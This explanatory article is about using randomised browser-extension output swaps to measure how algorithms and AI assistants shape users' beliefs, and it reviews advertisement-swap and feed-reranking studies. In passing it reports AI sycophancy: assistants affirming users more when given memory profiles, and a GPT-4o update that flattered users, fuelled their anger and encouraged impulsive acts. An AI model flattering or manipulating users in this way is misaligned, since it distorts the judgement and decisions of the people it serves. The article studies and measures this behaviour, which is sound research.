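# Randomised swapping of outputs in the user's browser as a way to measure how AI assistants change beliefs and behaviour

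## The question and the basic method

An output swap is an experimental technique for finding out how an algorithm affects the people who use it. Volunteers install a small program in their web browser and use a website as usual. The program replaces some of what the site's algorithm would have shown them with, for example, another user's advertisements or a reply from a different AI model. Researchers randomly choose whose pages change, then compare those people with people whose pages stayed the same. The company that runs the website takes no part. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) set out the design in *Sociotechnical Audits*, in an experiment that exchanged advertisements between paired users. Researchers have since used related designs on social media feeds and on the AI answers in search results.

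A harder question is whether the technique can also measure how an AI assistant affects its users over weeks. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot that answers questions, drafts text and often gives personal advice. Companies can make an assistant engagement-tuned by training or adjusting it on signals of use or approval, such as time spent, return visits or thumbs-up ratings. People tend to like agreement, so such an assistant may end up flattering its users, who may then form worse beliefs or make worse decisions.

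### Why usage records are not enough

Suppose Nadia has quarrelled with her sister over the care of their mother, and she asks a chatbot for advice most evenings for a month. At first she thinks they both behaved badly, but by the end of the month she is sure her sister is to blame and has stopped returning her calls. The company that runs the chatbot has every message. Did the chatbot change her mind?

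The messages have several possible explanations. The assistant may have talked her into it. She may have been heading there anyway and used the chatbot as a diary that replied. Or the quarrel may have got worse for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, which hardened her view and gave her more to ask about.

Many assistants carry earlier conversations and stored notes about the user (their "memory") into new replies, so the assistant a person uses in week four is somewhat different from the one they used in week one. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, then generated fresh advice with and without that material to measure sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not that is warranted. With a memory profile of the user, sycophancy rose by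 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. If Nadia's chatbot agrees with her more by the end of the month, some of that agreement may result from her own earlier conversations with it.

More data doesn't solve this problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They mostly measured the *potential* for such harm, because a transcript often leaves out what users value and what they go on to do, as with Nadia's unreturned calls.

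Comparing Nadia with people who use chatbots less doesn't help much either, because heavy users already differ from light users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of people account for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a related four-week trial with 981 people, found that those who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers randomly assigned only text or voice and the kinds of topic, and participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a five-minute daily task. The analysis adjusts for initial loneliness, but a break-up in week two could still have caused both the loneliness and the long chats.

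Following people for longer doesn't make the direction of cause any clearer. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults for a year. On a single-question measure of emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later.

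### Auditing the algorithm and auditing the user

Researchers outside the companies have an established way to test an algorithm, called an algorithm audit, in which they vary the inputs and record the outputs. To audit Nadia's chatbot, they could submit the same quarrel a thousand times, changing only the memory profile or which sister tells the story, and count how often the reply favours the sister telling it.

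Auditors often use sock puppets, accounts they run themselves and pass off as ordinary users. Lam and colleagues describe an early example from 2015, in which researchers gave the accounts identical browsing behaviour and found that Google showed more advertisements for high-paying jobs to those registered as male. Real people would have made that comparison less clear, and the field has tended to leave them out. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened some 500 papers, identified 62 audits, and excluded nine studies because they examined human rather than machine behaviour.

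The fake users have become much more lifelike. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model with a written persona operated each account and decided what to like and whom to follow. The researchers found that X's algorithmic feed amplified toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts relative to the chronological feed. This is strong evidence about what X serves, but it doesn't show what the posts do to a reader. The researchers fixed each persona in advance so that they could vary only the account's stated age, gender or location, which meant that three weeks of polarising posts could not shift a persona's politics.

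Researchers could let the simulated users change their minds, and Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They had 391 people in the UK rate their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, then asked six models to play each participant. When given a person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no overall lean in one direction, but they were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 of a point for the average individual on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the starting view from demographics and personality, all six failed. The simulated participants also changed their views more often than the real ones did, but by less, so a simulated Nadia would change her view slightly every evening, while the real Nadia might keep hers for three weeks before changing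 it.

Measuring how outputs affect people requires a user audit, an experiment that varies the outputs people see and records how they respond. A sociotechnical audit combines a user audit with an algorithm audit of the same system. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) did both by recording what X showed consenting users and using a browser extension to impose either the chronological or the algorithmic timeline. Each audit covers a gap in the other. An algorithm audit might establish that a chatbot sides with the person telling the story without establishing that this sways anyone, while a user audit might establish that people are swayed by replies no commercial chatbot would give them.

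### Random assignment and effect size

Suppose researchers recruit several hundred people like Nadia, who all use the same chatbot for advice, and randomly assign half to a treatment group and half to a control group. Software replaces the chatbot's replies to the treatment group and leaves those to the control group unchanged. Because assignment is random, with enough people the two groups will be about equally lonely, stubborn and likely to be in the middle of a family row, and they will also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure. If their beliefs then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in replies caused the gap.

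The researchers also measure everyone before the swap begins, because people usually differ from each other far more than a month of chat is likely to change them. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end with a coefficient of 0.88, close to one for one. Adjusting for each person's starting point removes much of the variation between people.

A raw difference between groups is hard to interpret, since one questionnaire runs from 1 to 4 and another from 0 to 10. Researchers therefore divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter around their average. The result is a standardised effect size, most often Cohen's *d*:

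*d* = (treatment average − control average) ÷ pooled standard deviation

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial of a chatbot for people in distress after a break-up. After one session, 94 people in the chatbot group rated how likely they were to recommend it at an average of 7.92 out of 10. The 109 people in the control group, who had answered survey questions without a chatbot, gave their version an average of 5.80. The gap is 2.12 points and the pooled standard deviation is about 2.3, so *d* is 0.92, which is a large effect by the usual rule of thumb (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 74% of the time.

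A different 203 people would have produced slightly different averages. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Here the range is roughly 0.63 to 1.21. If it had included zero, the results would have been consistent with no effect.

A belief measured a month later is usually much harder to change than how much someone likes a chatbot minutes after using it, so a *d* of 0.92 for liking is also a poor basis for predicting the effect on belief.

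### Where the software acts

The browser program makes what engineers call a client-side intervention, meaning that it acts on the assistant's reply after the company has sent it and before the user sees it. When Nadia types a question into a web page, her browser sends it to the company's servers. The company's software adds whatever it has stored about her, the model writes a reply, and the server sends the reply back. Outsiders can't change any of these steps. But once the reply reaches Nadia's own machine, the client, a browser extension (an add-on that she has installed and given permission to) can hold, edit, hide or replace it before the page displays it.

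The method works on live websites. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that intercepts X's response before it reaches the page, sends the posts to the researchers' server to be scored and reordered, and returns the altered version to the page. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) provide a guide and open code for such experiments, which can also rewrite posts or insert survey questions into the feed.

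Working in the browser limits the method. As Piccardi and colleagues point out, an extension normally has only the posts that the platform has already picked. If the platform picks for engagement, researchers may be reordering only high-engagement posts. A chatbot gives them even less to work with, because it sends a single finished reply. The replacement has to come from another source, and the choice of source determines what the experiment measures.

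### How this differs from a company's A/B test

Technology companies routinely run randomised experiments on their users. In an A/B test, a company gives some users one version of its product and others another, then compares the results. An output swap uses the same statistics but differs in who controls the experiment, how far it reaches and what it is for.

The company has far more control and reach than a client-side researcher. It can alter the training, the memory or the model itself, and it can include people on their phones who would never install an extension. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of experimenting on social media and rates company-run experiments high on control, realism and scale. It rates client-side experiments low on control, because an extension cannot affect how the platform generates or ranks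 content, and warns that a change to the website can break the experiment. The advantage for client-side researchers is that they don't need a company to approve their question.

The purpose of an experiment matters, as OpenAI's experience in April 2025 illustrates. The company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. It began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI had run an A/B test before the release. The new version did well on the measures tracked, which were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term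 feedback without fully allowing for how people's use changes over time.

Ratings of that kind can even be higher for potentially harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Counts of activity would also miss a change in what Nadia thinks of her sister. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), for example, reports a field experiment that assigned 9,586 users of a chatbot platform to either a relational or a non-relational persona and measured outcomes such as messages, minutes and files created.

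A company can ask users about their beliefs or loneliness in an A/B test, and OpenAI staff co-authored the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. But the company decides whether to ask and whether to share the results with outsiders.

### Four comparisons that are easily confused

The question "What did the chatbot do to Nadia?" is incomplete without a comparison. At least four comparisons are possible, and people often cite evidence about one as if it settled another.

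The first comparison is between using an assistant and not using one. Nadia's counterpart spends the month without a chatbot and does something else with the time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and at a four-week follow-up the word games had proved more habit-forming. A result like this bears on whether to use a chatbot at all, but not on how companies ought to train one.

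Other studies compare one assistant with another, so everyone gets advice and only the adviser differs. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study of personal advice, is of this type. Two commercial products differ in tone, length and accuracy as well as in how readily they agree, so a difference in outcome could come from any of these.

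Comparing personalised with unpersonalised replies keeps the model the same but removes its information about the user. This is an ablation, the removal of one component of a system to learn what it contributes. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, found more deferential and agreeable wording with memory switched on and more neutral wording with it off. Personalisation is not the same as flattery, though, because an assistant that remembers the mother's diagnosis may simply give Nadia better advice.

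The last comparison is between assistants tuned for engagement and assistants that are not. Most of the public worry is about this comparison, and it is the hardest to set up, because it requires two assistants that differ only in whether their training used signals of use or approval. The faulty GPT-4o and the version that replaced it differ in other ways too. The faulty update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspects that the changes caused the problem together. An assistant without engagement tuning may also be sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a program that scores replies during training) built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it too sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort the user's judgement.

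The sections that follow examine which of these four comparisons an output swap can make.

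## Exchanging advertisements between paired users

Most online advertising is personalised, meaning that automated systems use data about each person to choose which advertisements they see. The advertising industry assumes that people respond better to advertisements chosen for them. Lam and colleagues tested this by showing people a week of advertisements chosen for somebody else.

Advertising suits a client-side intervention. The advertisements a person sees in a day come from many companies' systems, so no single company could run the experiment on all of them, but they all appear in that person's browser.

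### The Intervenr system

Lam and colleagues built a system called Intervenr for this kind of study. It consists of a Chrome extension on each participant's computer, a central server that stores the data and controls the experiment, a website for participants, and scripts that process the data overnight.

Suppose Nadia takes part. She creates an account on the website, answers questions about her background and installs the extension. For the first week, her pages look the same as usual. The extension records each advertisement it detects on any site she visits, whether it appeared on her screen, and whether she clicked on it. Anything she does in an incognito window stays out of the study. On the website, she can look through everything the system has collected and delete whatever she likes. Of the 244 people who finished the study, 62 deleted something, typically about nine advertisements.

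At the end of the week, Nadia receives an email with a link to a survey that the server has built from the advertisements it collected. From then on, each time an advertisement loads on one of her pages, the extension removes it, fetches one from another participant's collection and inserts that one in the same position. It also records the advertisement she would otherwise have seen. After a week of swapping, she takes a second survey, which ends the study.

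The researchers built the extension on AdNauseam, an open-source ad blocker. A blocker already detects advertisements to hide them, so the researchers only had to add code to fill the space left behind. When one of the researchers counted the advertisements by hand on 150 pages that participants had visited, the extension's median detection rate was 80%. The extension couldn't replace advertisements it didn't detect, so in the second week Nadia would still have seen some that were meant for her.

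### Why the researchers used real advertisements

The researchers paired participants at random at the start of the study. If Nadia's partner is Owen, a keen angler, she sees his advertisements for fishing rods during the second week, and he sees those the advertising systems chose for her.

Owen's advertisements are a realistic set because advertisers delivered them to a real person. The main thing wrong with them for Nadia is that they were meant for Owen. Showing everyone arbitrary advertisements from a stock collection would have been simpler, but Nadia might have disliked those because they were badly made, out of date or an odd mixture that no real person would receive.

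Random pairing also produces pairs that range from very similar to very different. An exchange barely changes the advertisements seen by two anglers of the same age in the same town, but it greatly changes those seen by Nadia and Owen. In principle, researchers could use this variation to see whether a worse match produces a bigger effect. Lam and colleagues give this possibility as a reason for the design, although their published results average over all the pairs.

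### Participants and surveys

The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for a fee. About 5,600 people completed a one-minute screening questionnaire, and 1,310 of them signed up. The researchers selected 600, including everyone who did not identify as white, so that they could compare groups. Of these, 402 completed the set-up, 344 the week of observation, 319 the first survey, 251 the week of swapping and 244 the final survey. Some of those who dropped out had not kept the extension running, and others had not seen enough advertisements to continue. Such losses can bias a result if those who leave differ from those who stay.

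Intervenr collected 537,945 advertisements. The 244 people who finished accounted for 314,762 of them, including the 104,669 that the software inserted during the swap. Only 21% scrolled into view, and participants clicked on 123, or about one for every two people over the fortnight. Advertisers care about clicks, but 123 is far too few to compare one week with another, so the main results come from the surveys.

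Each survey began with a collage of up to 40 advertisements that the participant had seen in the previous week. Participants rated their interest in the advertisements and how well they felt the advertisements represented them, both on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. They also estimated how many they recognised. The question about representation was included because advertisers often tailor images to a person's presumed identity, which might affect how people see themselves. That question didn't come very close to measuring an effect on belief, but it came closer than anything else in the study.

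Participants then rated up to 24 single advertisements, some meant for them and some meant for their partner. Both surveys included both kinds.

### How people responded to the swap

Average interest in the collage fell from 3.89 for people's own advertisements in the first week to 2.74 for their partner's in the second (*d* = 0.56). The feeling of being represented fell from 4.10 to 2.77 (*d* = 0.63). When participants rated advertisements one at a time, average interest was 3.72 for their own and 2.93 for their partner's. So personalisation made a difference, though participants rated even the personalised advertisements only about neutral.

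These values of *d* were calculated with a slightly different formula from the one in the previous section. The same people were measured twice, and their average change was divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Dividing by the spread of ratings in the first week instead would give about 0.61 for interest and 0.80 for representation. Both versions are legitimate, but readers should check which one a study uses before comparing its *d* with another study's.

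Participants remembered advertisements poorly. In the first survey, they correctly recognised 40.9% of the individual advertisements they had seen and wrongly recognised 20.8% of those they had not. In the second, correct recognition was about the same, at 43.0%, but false recognition had risen to 27.4%. Lam and colleagues suggest that people may have been recognising the kind of advertisement they usually got, even though the software had removed those particular ones. Participants may instead have seen the advertisements elsewhere, on a phone or in an incognito window. Under either explanation, asking people what an algorithm showed them is less reliable than recording it.

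The swap may also have affected some groups more than others. Black participants began with the most interest in their own advertisements, averaging 5.00 compared with 3.70 for white participants. Interest fell by 1.34 points among women and 0.93 among men, and by somewhat more among Black, Asian and Hispanic participants than among white ones. Lam and colleagues conclude that personalisation may be worth more to people outside the groups that advertisers treat as the default. The evidence is weak, because the study included only 30 Black and 13 non-binary participants, and the combined effect of race and gender on the size of the fall was statistically significant for interest but not for representation or recognition.

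### The missing control group

The researchers paired Nadia with another user at random, but they swapped everyone's advertisements in the second week. The study therefore has no control group of people who kept seeing their own advertisements throughout the fortnight.

This matters because anything else that changed between the two weeks would also look like an effect of the swap. Advertisers might have launched duller campaigns in the second week. People might have grown tired of the study, or given lower ratings the second time because they had already answered the same questions.

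The same research group's next browser experiment, reported in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, shows that the worry is justified. In it, 243 people used X normally for a week, then spent one week restricted to the algorithmic timeline and one restricted to the chronological timeline, in random order. Average satisfaction with X was 3.38 out of 5 in the normal week, 3.23 with the chronological timeline and 3.21 with the algorithmic one. Because satisfaction fell about as much with either timeline, the likelier causes are the passage of time, the study itself, or the loss of choice between timelines (43% of participants had used both in the normal week). Had the researchers imposed only the chronological timeline, they might well have blamed the drop on chronological order.

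This objection doesn't undermine the finding that people prefer advertisements targeted at them, because that finding doesn't depend on the second week. In the first survey, before any swapping, participants rated advertisements meant for them and advertisements meant for their partner. They preferred their own, even after the analysis adjusted for whether they had already seen each one. Both ratings came from the same person on the same day, so neither time nor dropout between the weeks can explain the difference. The missing control group is a bigger problem for the second week, which was meant to show how people respond after seeing their partner's advertisements for a while.

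### Did people get used to their partner's advertisements?

Lam and colleagues claim that people got used to the swap within a week. Between the first survey and the second, interest in individual advertisements meant for the partner rose by 16.9%, while interest in people's own fell by 1.6%. The feeling of being represented rose by 17.7% for the partner's advertisements and 2.0% for their own. The researchers infer that much of the success of personalised advertising may come from repeated exposure, which would mean that Nadia likes her usual advertisements partly because she is used to seeing them. Lam (2023) put this more strongly in a later summary, *Broadening the Algorithm Auditing Lens to Investigate Targeted Advertising*, writing that targeting works "likely via repeated exposure rather than inherent user benefit".

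It's a plausible idea, but the analysis doesn't establish it. The claim is that ratings of the partner's advertisements rose by more than ratings of people's own, so the quantity to test is

change in the gap = (partner's after − partner's before) − (own after − own before)

Statisticians call this an interaction, here between the phase of the study and whose advertisements people were rating. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) explains that anyone who claims two effects differ needs to test the difference between them. Of the 513 neuroscience articles it reviewed, 79 compared two effects incorrectly, without this test, and 78 did so correctly.

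Lam and colleagues report a statistical model with a term for phase and a term for whose advertisement it was, but no interaction between the two. The phase term measures whether ratings shifted overall from the first survey to the second. It was significant for recognition but not for interest or representation. The non-significant results don't refute acclimation, since flat ratings for one kind of advertisement could partly hide a rise for the other. But the claim of acclimation then depends on follow-up comparisons, which the paper reports as percentages without testing whether the two changes differ.

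The rise is also smaller than the paper suggests. Lam and colleagues state that the percentage increases are more than one point on the 7-point scale. A 16.9% rise would equal a full point only if the starting average were about 5.9, and interest in the partner's advertisements was far lower. If 2.93 was the average after the rise, interest rose by 0.42 points from about 2.51. If 2.93 was the average before, interest rose by 0.50 points. The same calculation for representation gives 0.47 to 0.56. Someone may have taken 16.9% of the scale's full range, six points from 1 to 7, which is just over one point. A caption in the paper describes the change as a slight increase, which fits half a point better.

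Percentages can also mislead if researchers calculate them for each person and then average them. Suppose one participant's rating goes from 2 to 4 and another's goes from 4 to 2. The average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25%, because the first rating rose by 100% and the second fell by 50%. The paper doesn't specify which calculation produced its figures. This probably isn't the whole explanation for the rise, because the same bias would also have raised the figure for people's own advertisements, which stayed close to zero.

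Even if the rise is real and amounts to half a point, exposure is only one possible cause. After a week of advertisements for fishing rods, Nadia may have lowered her standards for what counts as interesting. She had also seen a few of Owen's advertisements in the first survey, before the swap began, and may have rated the second batch differently just because the exercise was familiar.

The data could help to separate these explanations. In the second week, some of Owen's advertisements appeared on Nadia's screen, while others loaded further down the page, where she never scrolled. If exposure to advertisements makes people like them, the ones she saw should score higher than the ones she missed. This would be close to a randomised test, because the software, rather than an advertiser, picked which of Owen's advertisements went into which space. The second survey covered both kinds, but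 the paper doesn't compare them directly. It does report that people slightly preferred advertisements they had not seen, but this is weak evidence about exposure either way, because the unseen group included their own displaced advertisements and the seen group did not.

A better design would leave a random half of the pairs unswapped and give both halves the same two surveys. If interest in a partner's advertisements rose by half a point among swapped people and did not change among the others, the passage of time and repeated surveys could not explain the rise. Intervenr can support a design like this. An early description of Intervenr proposed a study of political news with a month of observation, followed by a month in which researchers would randomly assign people to one of three altered versions of the news or to a control group, with a survey every week.

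### Reach and duration

Lam and colleagues acknowledge other limits, the most glaring of which, they say, is that Intervenr works only on desktop computers. Participants almost certainly kept seeing their own advertisements on their phones, which would have weakened the swap, and the roughly 15% of American adults who rely on a smartphone alone could not take part. The researchers argue that acclimation might therefore have been stronger if the swap had also covered phones. That follows if the effect is real, but the study would still have lacked a control group.

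Participants could also have avoided the swap by turning the extension off or using an incognito window. They reported almost never doing so, but the researchers did not track it, and people may not like to admit this to the researchers paying them. Google had also announced changes to Chrome's extension rules that could make later studies of this kind harder.

A two-week study with one week of swapping can't show whether people would keep growing fonder of the other set of advertisements, level off or turn against it. Lam and colleagues advise researchers who study effects on people to run for four weeks or longer. This is probably the most useful advice in the paper for studying assistants, because an assistant might change what someone thinks of her sister only slowly. A longer study also makes a control group more necessary, because more can happen to people in a month than in a week.

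### What an exchange between users removes

Exchanging outputs breaks the match between person and output while leaving the group's overall pool of advertisements roughly the same. This removes personalisation in a broad sense. Owen's advertisements for fishing rods don't match Nadia's interests, but they may also not match her age, her region or the page she is reading. The experiment removes all of these kinds of match together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

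Whatever the advertisements have in common stays in place. As a simple model, suppose a person's rating of an advertisement is the sum of two parts: its general appeal, *g*, and a bonus, *m*, when it suits that person. Then

own advertisements − partner's advertisements = (*g* + *m*) − *g* = *m*

If advertisers discovered a trick that made every advertisement more eye-catching and raised *g* by a full point for everyone, the result of the swap would still be *m*. The experiment would not detect the trick's effect, even if it were large across the whole population.

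Tuning a system for engagement can affect both how it tailors outputs to each user and what it shows everyone. An advertising system that learns from clicks may learn that Owen clicks on fishing rods, and exchanging his advertisements with Nadia's removes that advantage. It may also learn that everybody clicks on countdown timers, in which case both users still see them after the exchange. Similarly, if training on thumbs-up ratings has taught a chatbot to flatter everyone, a flattering reply written for Owen is still flattering when it reaches Nadia. An exchange between users can therefore test personalised outputs against unpersonalised ones, but testing an engagement-tuned system against one without that tuning requires replacement outputs from outside the system.

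In a later experiment, reported in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install an extension that either hid 82% of advertisements or replaced the closely targeted ones with untargeted ones. Hiding advertisements increased time on Facebook by only 6%. Replacing them is more similar to Lam and colleagues' swap, while hiding them tests whether advertisements have any effect at all.

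Facebook has run a version of the second comparison for years by leaving a random subset of users without advertisements in their feeds. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, studied 53,083 users and found no significant difference in how much those with and without advertisements valued Facebook. This doesn't contradict the advertisement swap, because Nadia may much prefer her own advertisements to Owen's and still value Facebook about the same with or without any.

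Researchers can also change whether advertisements are personalised. Farronato (2026), in *Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization*, registered a trial in which an extension changes people's advertising settings on Google, Meta and Amazon to give them the opposite of what they are used to. The companies' own systems supply the unpersonalised advertisements, so nobody is shown a set chosen for someone else. This method depends on the companies offering such a setting and on the setting working as described.

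Some of these experiments run much longer. The registration for *Advertising and the Cost of Search* describes a field experiment that randomly assigned people in the United States to one of three advertising environments for three months. One group had an ad blocker, and another had an anti-tracking extension that left only unpersonalised advertisements. Because the groups ran at the same time, a change in the season or the advertising market would have affected all of them.

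## Reordering a social media feed

A browser extension can change the order of a person's social media feed while keeping the posts that the platform chose for them, whereas the advertisement swap gave people items chosen for somebody else. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X to test whether hostile political posts make people colder towards supporters of the other party. Political scientists call this coldness affective polarisation, to distinguish it from disagreement over policy. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

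### How the extension changes the order

Suppose Nadia supports the Democrats and opens X on her laptop in the summer of 2024. X's server sends her browser a batch of about 35 posts, five of them advertisements. The extension intercepts the batch and forwards it to the researchers' server.

A small language model on the server picks out the political posts, which takes about half a second. The server then sends those posts to a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with eight yes-or-no questions about each one. The questions cover topics such as dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counts as hostile if the larger model answers yes to at least four.

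The server then moves each hostile post down the feed by

places moved = position × score × 10

where the score is the number of yeses. A post in third place with a score of 5 moves down 150 places. The average participant viewed 158 posts a day, so Nadia would have to scroll for a long time to reach it. The server returns the new order to her browser, and the page displays it as usual.

These steps add about three seconds when a user first opens the feed, during which X's loading icon keeps turning. The delay itself might irritate people or drive them away, so the researchers gave the control groups the same delay by sending their posts through the same steps and returning them in their original order.

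### Two trials in opposite directions

The 1,256 people who completed the study were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and had feeds in which at least 5% of posts were political. For the first three days, the extension only recorded what they saw, to establish a baseline. For the next seven, it altered the treatment groups' feeds. The researchers ran two trials side by side, each with its own control group. One trial, with 727 people, moved hostile posts down the feed, and the other, with 529, added more of them near the top.

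Adding hostile posts was harder than pushing them down. The software can push a post down using only the batch that X has already sent. But hostile posts made up only about a tenth of the average feed, so the batch might contain few or none to move up. The researchers therefore needed another source. Piccardi and colleagues list three in their practical guide: writing new posts, monitoring accounts that are likely to produce suitable ones, and copying posts from other people's feeds. A newly written post needs working buttons for likes and replies, and monitoring accounts may require expensive access to data.

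The researchers copied hostile posts from other users' feeds. If X had recommended a hostile post to Owen within the past 24 hours, and Owen was a Democrat like Nadia, the software could insert that post into her feed. It picked at random from the 100 most hostile posts that met these conditions and that she had not already seen.

Pushing hostile posts down the feed reduced the number people saw by 91.2% relative to the control group, and adding hostile posts increased it by 23.1%.

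The day after the treatment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79).

Both intervals come close to including zero, so neither trial would be very convincing alone. Together they provide much stronger evidence, because they involved different people and their results went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, two results this extreme in the predicted directions would occur about once in 3,000 attempts.

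A similar trial should still recruit more people. The researchers chose sample sizes to give a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 points, but intervals this wide imply that the chance was little better than 50%.

Oddly, removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had about the same effect as adding less than a quarter. Both estimates are imprecise, so this could be due to chance. The added posts may also have been nastier than the removed ones, because the software drew them from the most hostile available.

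The borrowed posts may also have affected people for reasons other than hostility. X had picked them for other users, and the control group received no borrowed posts. Giving the control group borrowed posts about, say, gardening would have separated the effect of hostility from the effect of inserting unfamiliar material.

### Surveys inside the feed

The extension also placed short surveys among the posts, on a yellow background to make them stand out. Each asked Nadia to show on a slider how she felt about Republicans at that moment, or how strongly she felt one negative and one positive emotion. Participants answered about 13 surveys of each kind over the ten days.

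In the trial that pushed hostile posts down, the software was designed to put the survey directly after a hostile post's original position. A person in the control group therefore answered it just after scrolling past that post, while Nadia answered it at the same place without having seen the post.

Feelings towards the other party were 3.24 points warmer in the group that saw fewer hostile posts (interval 1.21 to 5.27) and 2.56 points colder in the group that saw more (0.59 to 4.53). On a 100-point scale, anger fell by 5.05 points and sadness by 3.68 when people saw fewer hostile posts. When they saw more, anger rose by 5.13 and sadness by 4.38. Neither trial affected how calm or excited people felt.

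The emotional effects were no longer detectable in the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived, which is plausible, but the final survey also used a different question. In the feed, people rated how angry they felt at that moment, but in the final survey they rated, on a five-point scale, how often they had felt angry over the past week. A question that depends on memory could easily miss a small difference.

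About three-quarters of participants reported that the extension had not affected their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many guessed the treatment and adjusted their answers to fit it.

The researchers found no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they posted, liked or shared. In the trial that pushed hostile posts down, however, the treatment group spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, about 10% less than the control group's 46.8. The trial was too small to show whether the reordering caused this difference, but a real drop of that size would matter to a company that sells advertising.

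### Five ranking algorithms over six months

A week on one platform can't show whether such effects build up. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months around the same election. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of five ranking algorithms, three of which they had selected through a competition:

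- The first moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties.
- The fourth replaced them with political posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.
- The fifth added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

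Among the 9,386 people in the analysis, the five algorithms together reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a tiny effect. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues describe this as similar to the 2.11 points in the earlier experiment, but that figure was only for warmth towards the other party. Part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling less warm towards their own party.

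The effect on polarisation was just significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If a treatment has no effect on ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test is about 40%. Still, all five algorithms reduced polarisation, though only two of the reductions were significant individually. These were 0.042 standard deviations for the algorithm that also moved outrage down and 0.044 for the one that added news.

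Six months of a better feed didn't produce much more change than one week, which suggests that the effect doesn't grow steadily. But the two experiments changed different things, and neither could alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people left some groups faster than others, but the later results come from a minority of unusually patient participants.

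Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues infer from the rise on X that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. But the extension measured only use on a computer, so some of the extra time on X could have replaced time on a phone.

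### Switching to a chronological feed

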